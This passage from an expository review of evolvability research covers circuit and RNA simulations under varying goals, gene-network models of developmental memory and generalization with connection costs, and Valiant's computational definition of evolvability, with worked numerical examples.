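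The lower pleiotropy figures for the circuits repeat, to some extent, the earlier finding that varying goals produce modular wiring. A standard algorithm divided each network into modules according to its connections. It can divide even a tangled network, so the modules it finds in a fixed-goal circuit need not correspond to the two XORs and the OR.

### Why the populations contained less genetic variety

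In the simulations, populations with a varying history had less genetic variety than fixed-goal populations, and variety fell further as the number of goals increased. Parter and colleagues measured variety by adding up the entropies of all genome positions with the goal held constant, so that a trigger's response to a switch did not count. The result contradicts another proposal of facilitated variation theory, that mutations become less often lethal and a population therefore carries more genetic variation, which gives it more starting points for adaptation. The faster adaptation of populations with a varying history must therefore come mainly from how individual genomes were built.

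In one RNA experiment, the target alternated between a structure with an open loop at positions 7 to 26 and one with a hairpin there. When the goal was always the open loop, nucleotides in this region varied widely, because an unpaired stretch has few requirements. Under alternating goals they varied much less, even when the loop was open, because the region had to be able to form a stem after one mutation. The open loop's sequence therefore stores information about the hairpin, even though its structure doesn't show it.

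The reduction in variety was pronounced in the region that switched, which fits stored information better than the alternative that the descendants of a few successful mutants may take over the population after each switch. A takeover would also reduce variety, but because the RNA molecules did not recombine, it would make the whole sequence more uniform.

This result shows that high evolvability does not require greater variety, but natural populations may still benefit from it. *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability* also found that RNA structures with larger neutral networks, which are more robust as phenotypes, had access to more variation. A population spread over a large network can collectively reach many phenotypes even if each member can reach few. Parter and colleagues expect variety to increase in more complex models, especially where separate local populations exchange genes.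 It might also increase when genomes are too small to store all the necessary information.

### A measure of facilitated variation

The researchers then combined the properties of a neighborhood into one number. They call a mutant useful if its phenotype differs from its parent's and has the same modular structure as the past goals. For circuits, that means a function in the goal language, apart from trivial ones. They multiplied the probability that a point mutation produces a useful mutant by the average distance between the parent's phenotype and those of its useful mutants. Then they divided by the same product for the non-useful mutants:

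FV = (p_useful × d_useful) / (p_non-useful × d_non-useful).

Two equally robust circuits can have different scores. For example, two circuits might each have 104 mutants, 60 of which compute the same function as the parent. If 20 of the first circuit's mutants are useful and differ from the parent in half of the truth table on average, while 24 are non-useful and differ in 40% of it, the circuit's score is (20 × 0.5)/(24 × 0.4), or about 1.04. If the second circuit has 8 useful mutants that differ in a quarter of the truth table on average and 36 non-useful ones that differ in 40%, its score is (8 × 0.25)/(36 × 0.4), or about 0.14.

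The measure gives higher scores to useful mutants that differ greatly from their parent. This suits goals that change half of a truth table at once, but the measure would be a poor guide if the next goal were only slightly different. "Useful" here means useful in principle, since most functions in the language never became goals.

The measure rose during evolution under both regimes, and significantly more under varying goals. Parter and colleagues attribute the rise under a fixed goal to growing robustness. A general drop in the number of mutations that have an effect would not raise the measure, because it stays the same if useful and non-useful mutants become rarer in equal proportion. Robustness must have made the non-useful mutants rarer, or closer to the parent, to a greater degree than the useful ones.

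### The cost of readiness

Circuits with high facilitated variation usually had more gates than the best circuits for their current goal. To test the effect of penalizing extra gates, the researchers took populations that had evolved under varying goals and already computed G1 perfectly. They then held the goal at G1 and subtracted 0.2 from a circuit's fitness for every gate above 10. In 30 such experiments, facilitated variation fell within a few tens of generations.

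The penalty for an eleventh gate was large, although Parter and colleagues describe the required selection pressure as slight. It lowered the score by 0.2, whereas each wrong row of the truth table lowered it by 1/16, or 0.0625. A perfect circuit with 11 gates, like the hand-built one, would score 0.8, less than the 0.8125 for a 10-gate circuit that got three rows wrong. We can therefore infer little from the speed of the decline about how long readiness would last under a mild penalty.

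The experiment also fixed the goal and introduced the penalty at the same time, and the article's main text reports no matching experiment in which goals kept switching under the same penalty. It is therefore unclear how well switching would protect evolvable circuits from pressure to become smaller. The type of penalty also matters. In the work of Clune and colleagues, a penalty on connections made networks more evolvable. Such a penalty discourages wiring between modules, whereas a penalty on gates removes spare parts, such as the inverters that make both XOR and EQ available in the hand-built circuit.

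Even without a penalty for gates, readiness for new goals has a drawback, because genomes near the edge of a neutral network lose more of their offspring to harmful mutations than genomes near the center. If the goal stops changing, selection should gradually favor the center again. Parter and colleagues therefore predict that organisms in constant conditions will become less evolvable.

### Which features explain memory and which explain generalization

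The position near an edge and the triggers explain memory because they put particular past solutions within one or two mutations. Neither requires modules, since populations also adapted quickly to each switch between suitably paired non-modular goals. Similarly, in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks that evolved under alternating targets became sensitive to mutation in ways that produced innovation, but they did not become more modular under any combination of settings.

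Both the circuits and the RNA had triggers, and in both a varying history helped with new-combination goals. Only the circuits also had reduced pleiotropy and neighborhoods rich in functions of the goal language, and only they had an advantage on novel-module goals. This would be expected if those two features allow one module to change into something new while the others keep working.

The facilitated-variation measure can't separate memory from generalization, because it counts a mutant as novel if its phenotype differs from its parent's, even if the lineage has had that phenotype before. For a circuit that solves G1, a mutant that computes an old goal therefore raises the score. Memory could explain some of the difference between the two histories. The same problem affects the enrichment of circuit neighborhoods if the researchers counted novelty the same way there.

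Circuits and RNA also differ in many other ways, so comparing them provides only weak evidence about causes. A more direct test would use a search algorithm to construct circuits that compute G1, are one mutation away from G2 and G3, and have either high or low pleiotropy. If low pleiotropy causes the generalization, low-pleiotropy circuits should adapt faster to novel-module goals, but both groups should return to the old goals equally fast.

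## Gene-network simulations that separate memory from generalization

Memory is easier to separate from generalization in simulated gene networks than in the circuits. A gene-regulatory network is a set of genes that raise or lower each other's activity and so turn a genotype into a phenotype. If the model is small enough, experimenters can list every target that follows a rule and evolve a network under a few of them. They can then count how often the network develops each target, including those its lineage never evolved under.

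### How one network can store several phenotypes

Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, gave the genotype two parts. G is a list of the genes' starting activities in the embryo. B is a table of interactions, in which the entry b_ij is the strength with which gene j raises gene i (if positive) or lowers it (if negative). Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, use the same model and write development as

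P(t+1) = P(t) + tanh(B × P(t)) − τP(t).

P starts equal to G and becomes the adult phenotype after ten steps. The function tanh keeps the total effect of the interactions on each gene between −1 and 1, and τ, set at 0.2, is the share of each gene's activity that decays per step. Each entry of P is a trait, and its sign matters most. If B contains only zeros, each trait depends on only one gene, which Kounios and colleagues call a direct encoding.

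Suppose two genes raise each other's activity with a strength of 0.4, and an embryo starts with activities of 0.5 and −0.1. After one step the activities are about 0.36 and 0.12, so the second gene has changed sign to match the first. An embryo that starts at −0.5 and 0.1 ends with both traits negative. The same B therefore produces ++ from some embryos and −− from others, and it corrects embryos that are partly wrong. A direct encoding can't do this, because G holds only one phenotype at a time.

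Watson and colleagues found that evolved networks can work as a memory of this kind. After evolving under several targets, a network could recreate past phenotypes from random values of G without further selection, and could also combine modules from those phenotypes in new ways. In this model, though, a lineage needs a mutation in G to move from one stored phenotype to another. *On the evolutionary origin of discrete phenotypic plasticity* describes a network with an added sensor gene that responds to the environment, so that one genotype can develop into different adults.

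The new combinations in the 2014 work are weaker evidence than they appear. According to the 2015 preprint of *How evolution learns to generalise*, Watson and colleagues had chosen targets with no correlations between modules. The past targets therefore contained no misleading pattern for the network to learn.

### Why selection on interactions resembles Hebbian learning

Hebbian learning is a rule for neural networks that strengthens the connection between two neurons when they are active at the same time. Selection on B changes interactions in the same direction, and a short calculation shows why.

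Let the target be a list S of signs, with s_i equal to 1 or −1 for trait i. The match between a phenotype and the target is

match = ½(1 + P·S/N),

where N is the number of traits and P·S is the sum of each trait multiplied by its target sign. If the interactions are weak, one step of development gives approximately

p_i = (1 − τ)g_i + the sum of b_ij g_j over all genes j.

A mutation that adds a small amount δ to b_ij changes trait i by δg_j, so it changes the match by δs_i g_j/(2N). Suppose selection has already given gene j the sign that the target requires. The change in the match is then

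δ × s_i s_j × |g_j|/(2N).

This is positive when δ has the same sign as s_i s_j. Selection therefore favors a more positive interaction between two traits when the environment requires them to have the same sign, and a more negative one when it requires opposite signs. Hebb's rule also changes connections according to the product s_i s_j.

The argument assumes that G adapts much faster than B, since selection would push an interaction the wrong way if it involved a gene that still had the wrong sign. It also assumes that mutations can alter interactions separately and that those that raise fitness tend to spread. Fitness must also keep rising as correct traits become stronger. If it depended only on the traits' signs, a genotype that already had them right would gain nothing from changing B. The calculation covers a single step with weak interactions, whereas development takes ten steps and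 the interactions grow.

Hebb's rule uses only the neurons' current activity, with no measure of success, whereas selection keeps changes that improve fitness. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) argue that this difference disappears when the current output is the fittest nearby, because strengthening what the network does then also strengthens what selection favors.

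Over several targets, the effects on each interaction add up, so B reflects the average of s_i s_j. With the targets ++ and −−, each trait averages zero, but the product of the two traits is 1 for both targets. The average product can therefore preserve information that is lost when each trait is averaged separately.

### Eight targets, three of them met

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues used this model to test whether remedies for overfitting in machine learning would also help evolution. Their phenotypes had 16 traits in four modules of four, and they drew the modules as the antennae, wings and other parts of an insect. Each module had two useful states that were exact opposites. For example, ++−− in one module stood for a pair of front wings and −−++ for their absence.

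Four modules with two states each allow 16 combinations. But reversing every sign in G also reverses every sign in the adult phenotype, so any network that can develop a pattern can also develop its opposite. Kouvaris and colleagues did not count the opposites as generalization, which left eight targets. The network evolved under three of them, and the other five were new-combination goals.

Fitness was the match with the current target minus a cost:

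fitness = match − λ × cost of connections.

The constant λ sets how much the cost matters, and it was zero in the basic experiments. A single genotype represented the average of a population and evolved by hill climbing. Each generation, it was mutated, and the mutant replaced it only if it was fitter under the current target. Since no lineages coexisted, selection could not favor those that would adapt better in the long term. Any ability to adapt to unseen targets had to arise as a side effect of mutations that immediately improved fitness.

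The researchers then fixed B, drew 5,000 random values of G, let each develop, and counted the resulting phenotypes. This is a stricter test than measuring how fast a population adapts, because no selection guides the network toward the new target.

### How the switching interval changes what a network stores

The total length of evolution was 24 million generations, and the target changed every K generations. The results depended strongly on K.

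| K | Periods | What the evolved network developed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 million | One average phenotype that matched none of the past targets |
| 40,000 | 600 | The three past targets often, and three unseen targets rarely |
| 2 million | 12 | The first two targets, but not the third |
| 4 million | 6 | Only the first target |

With K = 2, each trait took the sign it had in most of the three targets, which is the best compromise for a genotype without time to adapt to any one target. A single gene in G mutated each generation, by at most 0.1. If half of a gene's mutations go in the right direction and those move it by 0.05 on average, reversing it from −1 to 1 takes about 1,300 generations. So G settled between the targets, and B presumably reinforced the correlations between traits in that compromise.

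With K = 4 million, the lineage was exposed to every target twice but retained only the first, probably because B changed so much during the first period that almost any G then developed into the first target. When the target switched, G could no longer produce the signs that would have pushed B in a new direction.

A wide range of switching intervals between these extremes produced memory, but none produced a network that developed all eight targets. At K = 40,000, the network strongly favored the three targets used during its evolution. Switching at the right rate was therefore enough for memory and a little generalization.

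Learning systems behave similarly when their learning rate, the amount they change per example, is badly set. A slowly changing environment corresponds to a high learning rate because the lineage changes a lot in response to one target before it meets the next.

### The rise in test error

To see why generalization stayed weak, Kouvaris and colleagues followed the network over time with K = 20,000. One pass through the three targets took 60,000 generations, and they ran 150 passes. At intervals they compared the phenotypes the network developed with two ideal distributions. Training error measured the distance from a network that develops only the three past targets, and test error the distance from one that develops the whole class. Both used the formula

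error = the sum over phenotypes of (O − E)²/E,

where O is a phenotype's observed frequency and E its frequency in the ideal distribution. A network that developed the eight targets equally often would have a test error of 0. One that developed the three past targets equally often and nothing else would score 1.67.

Training and test error both fell at first. Training error then kept falling while test error began to rise, which is overfitting. The same selection process first made the networks somewhat better prepared for unseen targets, then undid part of that gain. A lineage measured early would have looked more evolvable than its descendants, even though the descendants recalled past targets better.

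In machine learning, a programmer can stop training when test error starts to rise. A lineage can't stop evolving, but noise or a fitness penalty for connections might have a similar effect. The researchers tested noise by adding random numbers to the target in every generation. Test error was lowest, at 0.34, when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0035, with each target trait set at 1 or −1. At that level, the unseen targets also became somewhat more frequent. But noise only delayed overfitting, and the network continued to drift toward the past targets.

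They also tested two penalties on connections, both divided by N². The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared interaction strengths, so it falls mainly on strong interactions. The L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute strengths, so it penalizes each unit of strength equally, whether the interaction is weak or strong. The L2 penalty stopped the rise in test error but left the network with about the same limited generalization as noise did. With the L1 penalty, test error fell to zero, and the network developed the whole class.

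One target never appeared in the basic experiment, with noise or with the L2 cost. The preprint identifies it as the pattern in which every trait has the sign that it had in the minority of past targets. Only the L1 cost made it accessible. (The three past targets and the three unseen ones add up to six of the eight, so another must also have been rare or absent. The published comparison left out phenotypes with a frequency below 1%.)

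### A toy case of the two costs

A smaller example shows why the L1 cost can do something that the L2 cost can't. This is an illustration with invented targets, and its values of λ aren't comparable with those in the experiment. Suppose there are four traits in two modules, and the lineage has met three targets:

++++, ++−− and −−++.

Two traits in the same module always have the same sign, so their correlation, measured here as the average of their product, is 1. For two traits in different modules, the product is 1 in ++++ and −1 in the other two combinations, so the correlation is −1/3. It would have been 0 if the lineage had also met −−−−, the one combination missing from the sample.

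Let c be a correlation and b the interaction that represents it. If we measure the fit by squared error and add an L1 cost, the best b minimizes

½(b − c)² + λ|b|.

The solution moves each interaction toward zero by λ and sets it to exactly zero if c is smaller than λ in size. With λ = ½, the interaction within modules falls from 1 to ½ and the one between modules disappears. With an L2 cost, the best b minimizes

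½(b − c)² + ½λb²,

which gives b = c/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the interactions become ½ and −1/6. Both have halved, and their ratio is the same as before.

We can score a pattern by multiplying the two traits' signs by their interaction for each pair, then adding the results for all six pairs of traits. Roughly, the network develops higher-scoring patterns more readily.

| Cost | Within modules | Between modules | Score of ++++ and −−−− | Score of ++−− and −−++ |
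|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 10/3 |
| L1, λ = ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L2, λ = 1 | ½ | −1/6 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

Without a cost, the network is biased against −−−−, the unseen combination, which is also the minority pattern of the three past targets. The L1 cost makes all four combinations equally easy. The L2 cost only reduces the difference in scores, which fits its modest effect in the experiment. Because the toy case is so small, its network without a cost is also biased against ++++, which the lineage has met, whereas the real network recalled all three past targets.

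The same reasoning applies approximately to the fitness formula in the experiment. The benefit of strengthening an interaction depends, on average, on how consistently the past targets favored it. Under L1, each small increase in strength adds the same penalty, which outweighs the benefit for a weakly favored interaction, so that interaction shrinks to zero. Under L2, the added penalty approaches zero as the interaction does, so even a weak correlation leaves some interaction behind.

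The toy case also shows how the L1 cost can fail. Any λ between 1/3 and 1 removes the accidental correlation and keeps the real one, but a λ above 1 removes both. In the experiment, test error was zero for λ from about 0.15 to 0.35. At 0.4 the network learned nothing, and both errors returned to the level of a network without interactions. (The article gives the successful range as values of ln λ, but its main result at λ = 0.22 and the failure at 0.4 imply that the range refers to λ itself.)

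### Speed of adaptation to the targets

Kouvaris and colleagues also measured how quickly networks adapt to a target, because developing an unseen target from a random embryo is not the same as adapting to it. They fixed B, started from random values of G and let only G evolve toward one target for up to 2,500 generations. They repeated this 1,000 times for each target and each kind of history: switching alone, with noise, with an L2 cost and with an L1 cost. They counted a run that never reached the target as 2,500 generations.

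Networks that had evolved with noise or either cost adapted faster than those that had evolved with switching alone, and the L1 networks improved most. Only the L1 networks adapted to the target that was missing from the other three kinds of network.

The reported speeds cover all eight targets, including the three past ones, so an average difference between histories reflects both memory and generalization. The missing target is better evidence of generalization because it was certainly unseen. The test had no targets from outside the class, such as the random goals that Parter and colleagues used as a control, so it could not rule out a general rise in adaptability. That explanation is unlikely, though, because the L1 network's range of phenotypes had shrunk from 65,536 possible sign patterns to the 16 modular ones (the eight targets and their opposites), which made it worse at producing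 everything else.

### Rugged landscapes without built-in modules

Kouvaris and colleagues built the modules into their targets. Kounios and colleagues asked whether evolution could find useful regularities where nobody had designed any modules. They used a single environment in which many different phenotypes were local fitness peaks, meaning that every small change to them lowered fitness. Fitness depended on pairs of traits:

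w = P C Pᵀ,

which multiplies each pair of traits by an entry c_ij and adds the results. A positive c_ij rewards two traits for having the same sign, and a negative one for having opposite signs. Whether changing a trait helps therefore depends on other traits, which geneticists call epistasis.

In one version, the 100 traits were the pixels of a 10 × 10 black-and-white image of concentric squares. Fitness depended only on pairs of neighboring pixels, and each pair scored best when its two pixels matched or differed as they did in the image. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, only the image and its negative gave every pair its best score.

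Evolution easily gets stuck on such a landscape. One patch of pixels may match the image while the patch beside it matches the negative, so that the only incorrect relations between neighboring pixels are along the border. If a pixel on a straight border has three neighbors in its own patch and one across the border, reversing it corrects one relation and breaks three. Removing the errors requires reversing the whole patch, but each of the first steps lowers fitness.

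The lineage evolved on this landscape in 1,600 episodes of 5,000 generations each. Before each episode, the program set G to random values to represent a period when the traits drifted without selection. B carried over between episodes, so it could accumulate information from the different peaks where they ended.

The researchers then tested B from different stages of evolution. They held it fixed, drew 1,000 random starting values of G and let G evolve until fitness stopped improving. Every attempt found one of the two best patterns when B had evolved for all 1,600 episodes, but none did with a direct encoding. The starting phenotypes were about equally fit, so the difference arose as G evolved. Random interaction tables did much worse than the evolved one at turning random embryos into fit adults, which rules out the possibility that just any network would have helped.

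This success was possible, even though nearly all the episodes from which B had learned ended at inferior peaks, because those peaks were wrong in different places. After one episode, B reflected a single flawed pattern. After two, the interactions on which both patterns agreed had grown stronger, and the others had weakened. By episode 100, B closely resembled the table C of relations between neighbors. Later it also acquired interactions between distant pixels, which C does not contain, and these agreed with the complete image.

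Suppose two distant pixels have the correct relation at 60% of the peaks and the wrong one at 40%. Their average product then has the correct sign and a magnitude of 0.2. Each peak is a poor guide to the image, but many peaks together contain enough information to reconstruct it. The range of embryos that developed into the best pattern began to grow before any episode had reached that pattern.

The other version, which was less favorable, had 40 traits, and each pair had a randomly chosen preference for equal or opposite signs. Usually no phenotype could satisfy every pair, because the first trait might need to match the second, and the second the third, while the first and third had to differ. Evolved networks still reached fitter phenotypes on average than a direct encoding did, and this held across 30 different landscapes. But their main advantage was finding the best phenotypes more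 reliably, since direct encoding sometimes found them too.

The final pattern was new to the lineage, but B had evolved under the same landscape that rewarded that pattern, so this is not generalization to an unseen goal in the sense used for the circuits. Each of the 30 random landscapes had its own network, and Kounios and colleagues did not report testing a network from one landscape on another. Their result shows that selection for immediate fitness can help a lineage find better solutions to an old problem. It does not show whether the same B would help with a related problem, and B could well be a handicap on an unrelated one.

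### Hand-made targets, slow interactions and tuned costs

The L1 cost succeeded because the correlations between modules were accidental: the experimenters had decided to count all eight combinations as correct, which can't be inferred from the three past targets. If two parts had to vary together in the future, for instance because one kind of wing only works with one kind of tail, the L1 cost could remove information that the lineage needed. Kouvaris and colleagues therefore limit their prediction about sparse networks to environments where dependencies between modules are weak or unimportant.

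In the rugged landscape with the image, the weak correlations between distant pixels were real, and they helped the network assemble the patches into a complete picture. A penalty on connections strong enough to delete weak correlations might have prevented this. So a preference for few connections is an assumption about the environment, and whether it helps depends on whether that assumption is true.

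All the unseen targets were also new combinations of old module states. A goal with a novel module would probably be much harder. In a network that has learned ++−− and −−++ as the two states of a module, the first two traits support each other and oppose the last two. The state ++++ violates four of the six relations within the module. Such a target may be impossible to reach while B stays fixed. If B can evolve, selection must first undo the relations it built. The circuits of Parter and colleagues had an advantage on novel-module goals, so these gene networks do not explain that part of the 2008 results.

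The researchers also chose how much more slowly B changes than G. Kouvaris and colleagues made the largest possible mutation of an interaction 3,840 times smaller than the largest mutation of a gene's starting value. Mutations of B were also rarer, although the article gives their probability as 1/2 in one place and 1/15 in another. Kounios and colleagues justify slow change in B by arguing that more sites in the genome affect a gene's activity than affect its interaction with another particular gene. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish a difference of this size, and a real mutation can abolish an interaction in one step. If B changed as quickly as G, each new target would probably overwrite what the network had learned from earlier ones. Translating the switching intervals that worked in the simulation into generations of a real species therefore requires knowing how fast that species'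 gene interactions evolve.

Kounios and colleagues simplified the evolution of B further. At the end of each episode, their program tried one increase and one decrease in each interaction and kept whichever raised fitness. Each change represented the combined effect of about 10,000 mutations. This procedure almost guarantees that each interaction changes in the direction that the Hebbian calculation predicts. Kouvaris and colleagues mutated all the interactions at once and tested only their combined effect on fitness, so their results are better evidence that ordinary mutation and selection can produce this kind of learning.

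Kouvaris and colleagues tuned the costs and the noise by comparing test errors, which they could calculate only because they knew all eight targets. No lineage has that knowledge, and in nature λ would depend on such things as the energy a cell uses to make regulatory proteins. The upper end of the successful L1 range was more than twice the lower end, so a real cost might fall within it by luck. But the simulations don't show why it would, and a cost only slightly above the range prevented all learning.

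A final limit is that B represents only relations between pairs of traits. *Evolutionary Connectionism* acknowledges that changing pairwise connections can't capture regularities that don't show up in pairs. Suppose the useful phenotypes have three traits, and the third is positive exactly when the first two agree, which is the EQ function that served as a subgoal for the circuits. The four possibilities are +++, +−−, −+− and −−+. Each trait is positive in half of them, and each pair agrees in half of them, so the average of every trait and of every pairwise product is zero. Selection on pairwise interactions would therefore have no consistent signal from which to learn the rule, even though it holds in every case.

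## Theories of when selection prepares a lineage for unseen goals

In the gene-network simulations, a mutation spread only if it raised fitness immediately, yet some networks came to produce targets that none of their ancestors had encountered. A long-standing objection holds that selection cannot do this. Watson and colleagues present the objection as a dilemma in *Evolutionary Connectionism*. Either selection is supposed to adapt organisms to an environment their lineage hasn't yet encountered, which it can't do, or it only finds designs that suited past environments, which is ordinary evolution and needs no further explanation.

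### How a design favored for present benefits can help later

Future goals have no influence on present selection, but selection under past goals can still favor a design that helps with new ones. The design may have spread because it has a property that was useful under all the past goals, rather than because it stores a solution to each. Whether that property helps with a new goal depends on whether the goal shares the structure that made the property useful, and selection can't guarantee that.

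Watson and colleagues cite *Evolution of adaptive phenotypic variation patterns by direct selection for evolvability* (Pavlicev, Cheverud and Wagner, 2011) for the finding that evolved correlations between traits can speed up adaptation when selection pushes steadily in one direction.

Suppose birds do better if both halves of the beak become longer. One gene has two equally common variants, a plus variant that lengthens the upper half and a minus variant that shortens it. A second gene determines whether these variants affect the upper half alone (the separate form) or both halves equally (the linked form). Each lengthened half adds 0.1 to fitness and each shortened half subtracts 0.1.

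| Form of the second gene | Fitness with the plus variant | Fitness with the minus variant | Average at the start | Average after one round of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Linked | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.04 |

The two forms start level. After one round of selection, 60% of the linked birds carry the plus variant, compared with 55% of the separate ones, so the linked form begins to spread. (This assumes that offspring inherit the two genes together. If mating reshuffles them completely, the averages become 1.03 and 1.015, and the linked form still gains.)

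Mutation is as random as before, but it now more often changes the phenotype in the direction selection favors. The linked form will also help if the climate later favors shorter beaks, a change the lineage has never experienced, as long as both variants are still present. But if a later environment favors a longer upper half and a shorter lower half, every linked bird has a fitness of 1 whichever variant it carries, so selection has no differences to act on and the linked form becomes a handicap.

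Toussaint and von Seelen (2007) call this kind of bias "structured variability". They attribute it to the organism's structure, on which the basic mechanisms of variation act. *Self-adaptive exploration in evolutionary search* gives a rule for which structure is best. Parts should vary independently if they contribute separately to fitness, so that improving one doesn't disturb another, and together if they contribute only when they fit each other. Under this rule, the circuit's module for inputs x and y should change independently of its module for w and z, while the two halves of a beak should change together.

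According to *Neutrality*, only neutral mutations let a lineage acquire such a structure without risking a loss of fitness, as when one XOR circuit turns into another with different neighbors. Draghi and Wagner (2008), in *Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model*, used a model in which the pleiotropic effects of genes could themselves evolve. They found that a changing environment favored one pattern of variability, the one that maximized evolvability.

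### Selection among lineages for evolvability

Evolvability might also increase because more evolvable lineages outcompete less evolvable ones. *Wanted*, a 2026 article on the population genetics of biological noise, treats evolvability as a by-product when it arises from direct selection and as an adaptation when it arises from indirect selection. Direct selection acts on a mutation's effect on its carrier, while indirect selection acts on its effect on the carrier's descendants through the further mutations they undergo.

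Indirect selection needs no foresight either, because it rewards lineages only after their useful mutants have appeared. But a lineage that produces more variants loses fitness now, because many of them are harmful. *Wanted* therefore argues that indirect selection increases variation only when the gain from useful variants outweighs the loss from harmful ones, and reduces it otherwise. *Development and selective grain make plasticity 'take the lead' in adaptive evolution* (Brun-Usan, Rago and colleagues, 2021) notes that biologists widely accept that the gains from evolvability are small on short timescales. Andreas Wagner (2022) suggests that a mutation that raises both fitness and evolvability can still spread for its direct benefit, with indirect selection adding to its advantage.

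The simulations differ in how much indirect selection they allow. Those of Kouvaris and colleagues had no competing lineages, so only direct selection operated. In the populations of Parter and colleagues, whichever lineage adapted first after a switch could take over, so selection among lineages favored evolvability, but only toward goals in the recurring set. No lineage gained from its potential on novel-module goals, because these appeared only in the tests. The advantage on those goals was therefore a by-product in both senses. *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports selection in bacteria for a locus that mutates 10,000 times faster than normal.

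A changing environment doesn't guarantee any of these outcomes. In simulations from *The variability of evolvability*, whether and how evolvability evolved differed greatly between fitness landscapes, so the pattern of selection alone did not predict it.

### Why no bias helps with every goal

A goal for a four-input circuit is a list of 16 outputs. If all 65,536 goals are equally likely, specifying one takes 16 bits of information. If the goal must be one of the 520 in the language, all equally likely, specifying it takes log₂ 520, or about 9 bits. A lineage whose design reflects the language therefore has about 7 bits of information about the next goal before it arrives.

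All of that information depends on the goal being in the language. If a goal is drawn uniformly from all 65,536 possible goals, each output is independent of the rest, so even when the correct outputs for 15 input combinations are known, the 16th is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Averaged over all these goals, every circuit scores exactly 0.5, however it evolved.

The same limit applies to mutants. A circuit has 104 single mutants, so at most 104 other functions are one mutation away. Suppose every mutant of one circuit computes a different function in the language, while the mutants of another compute 104 functions drawn at random from all possible functions.

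| | Mutants confined to the language | Mutants scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Goals one mutation away | 104 | 104 |
| Share of the other 519 goals in the language | 20% | 0.16% |
| Share of the 65,016 goals outside it | 0 | 0.16% |

The bias makes an average goal in the language more than a hundred times as likely to be within reach, but the total number of goals within reach is the same, so goals outside the language become less likely to be within reach. This loss is spread over so many goals that a small test wouldn't detect it. Parter and colleagues found no difference between the two histories on 35 random goals. That result shows the advantage didn't extend to random goals, but it doesn't rule out a small loss on them.

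Greater general adaptability can help a population with many goals because the population produces more distinct mutants, but it also brings more harmful mutations.

### Valiant's definition of evolvability

The counting argument assumes nothing about how selection searches. In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of evolvability that takes the search into account. Under it, a target is evolvable if mutation and selection can reach it with realistic resources. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (Fidalgo and Ye, 2025) restates the definition and tests it by simulation.

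An environment presents an organism with n conditions, each 1 (true) or −1 (false), which occur together with probabilities given by a distribution D. An ideal function f gives the best response to every combination x, also as 1 or −1, and the organism's current response is a hypothesis r. The performance of r is

Perf(r) = the sum of f(x) r(x) D(x) over all x.

It equals 1 if r always agrees with f, 0 if r is right half the time and −1 if r is always wrong.

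In each generation, the current hypothesis has a limited set of mutants, and a sample of inputs is used to estimate how well each one performs. A mutant is beneficial if it outperforms the current hypothesis by at least a tolerance t, and neutral if their performance differs by less than t. If any mutants are beneficial, one of them replaces the current hypothesis, and otherwise a neutral one does.

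A class of functions is evolvable over D if this process, starting from any hypothesis, very probably reaches a performance above 1 − ε for every target in the class. The number of mutants and generations may grow only as a polynomial in n and 1/ε, such as n² or n³/ε. This excludes searches that succeed by trying exponentially many possibilities.

Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions, which are ANDs of some of the inputs with none negated, are evolvable when all input combinations are equally likely. He also showed that parity functions, which are true when an odd number of a chosen set of inputs are true, are not evolvable under the same distribution. XOR is the parity function of two inputs.

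Suppose the target depends on three inputs, and consider hypotheses of the same type that use none, one, two or all of them:

| Correct inputs used | Performance when the target is a conjunction | Performance when the target is a parity function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Selection can build a conjunction one input at a time because each correct input improves the score. With a parity function, the score doesn't improve until all the inputs are correct. A learner that could examine individual examples could still work out a parity function by solving equations, but selection can't because it acts only on a total score.

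Other types of hypothesis have the same problem. When all inputs are equally likely, the squares of any hypothesis's performances against all 2ⁿ parity functions add up to 1, so a hypothesis can have a performance of at least 0.01 on no more than 10,000 of them. With 50 inputs there are about 10¹⁵ parity functions, so a lineage that tested a billion hypotheses would reach that performance on at most 1% of them.

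Valiant's framework concerns reaching a single target, with no earlier goals. It requires success from any starting hypothesis, so a proof that a class is evolvable gives no reason to think that a relevant history would make a lineage faster. But the parity calculation also holds wherever the lineage starts, so no sequence of past goals could prepare a lineage for all parity functions of many inputs. A history could still help with a small subset, such as those that differ from the last goal by a single input. The XOR subgoals in the circuits don't contradict the theorem, because each involves only two inputs and can be found by chance.

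### Simulations of Valiant's framework

Fidalgo and Ye simulated six classes of function with 5 to 50 variables. They estimated performance from 1,000 random inputs per generation, set t at 0.01 and counted a run as successful if its performance on 5,000 further inputs exceeded 0.95. Parity functions evolved with 5 variables but not with 10 or more. Monotone conjunctions evolved in little more than one generation on average, whatever the number of variables.

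That speed is suspicious because a hypothesis can pass the test before evolution has found any relevant input. A conjunction of ten inputs is true for only one input combination in 1,024, so a hypothesis that always outputs "false" has a performance of 0.998. Such a hypothesis passes even when the conjunction has only six inputs, and targets drawn at random from 20 or more inputs will often have that many. In one set of runs, Fidalgo and Ye even started every conjunction from a hypothesis of this kind.

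This problem may also explain a result that has been attributed to flat regions in the search space. Runs on general conjunctions, which may contain negated inputs, succeeded 80% of the time with 10 inputs and nearly always with more inputs. A target drawn from 10 inputs may be just short enough that always answering "false" no longer passes. The results for conjunctions are therefore poor evidence that evolution found the targets.

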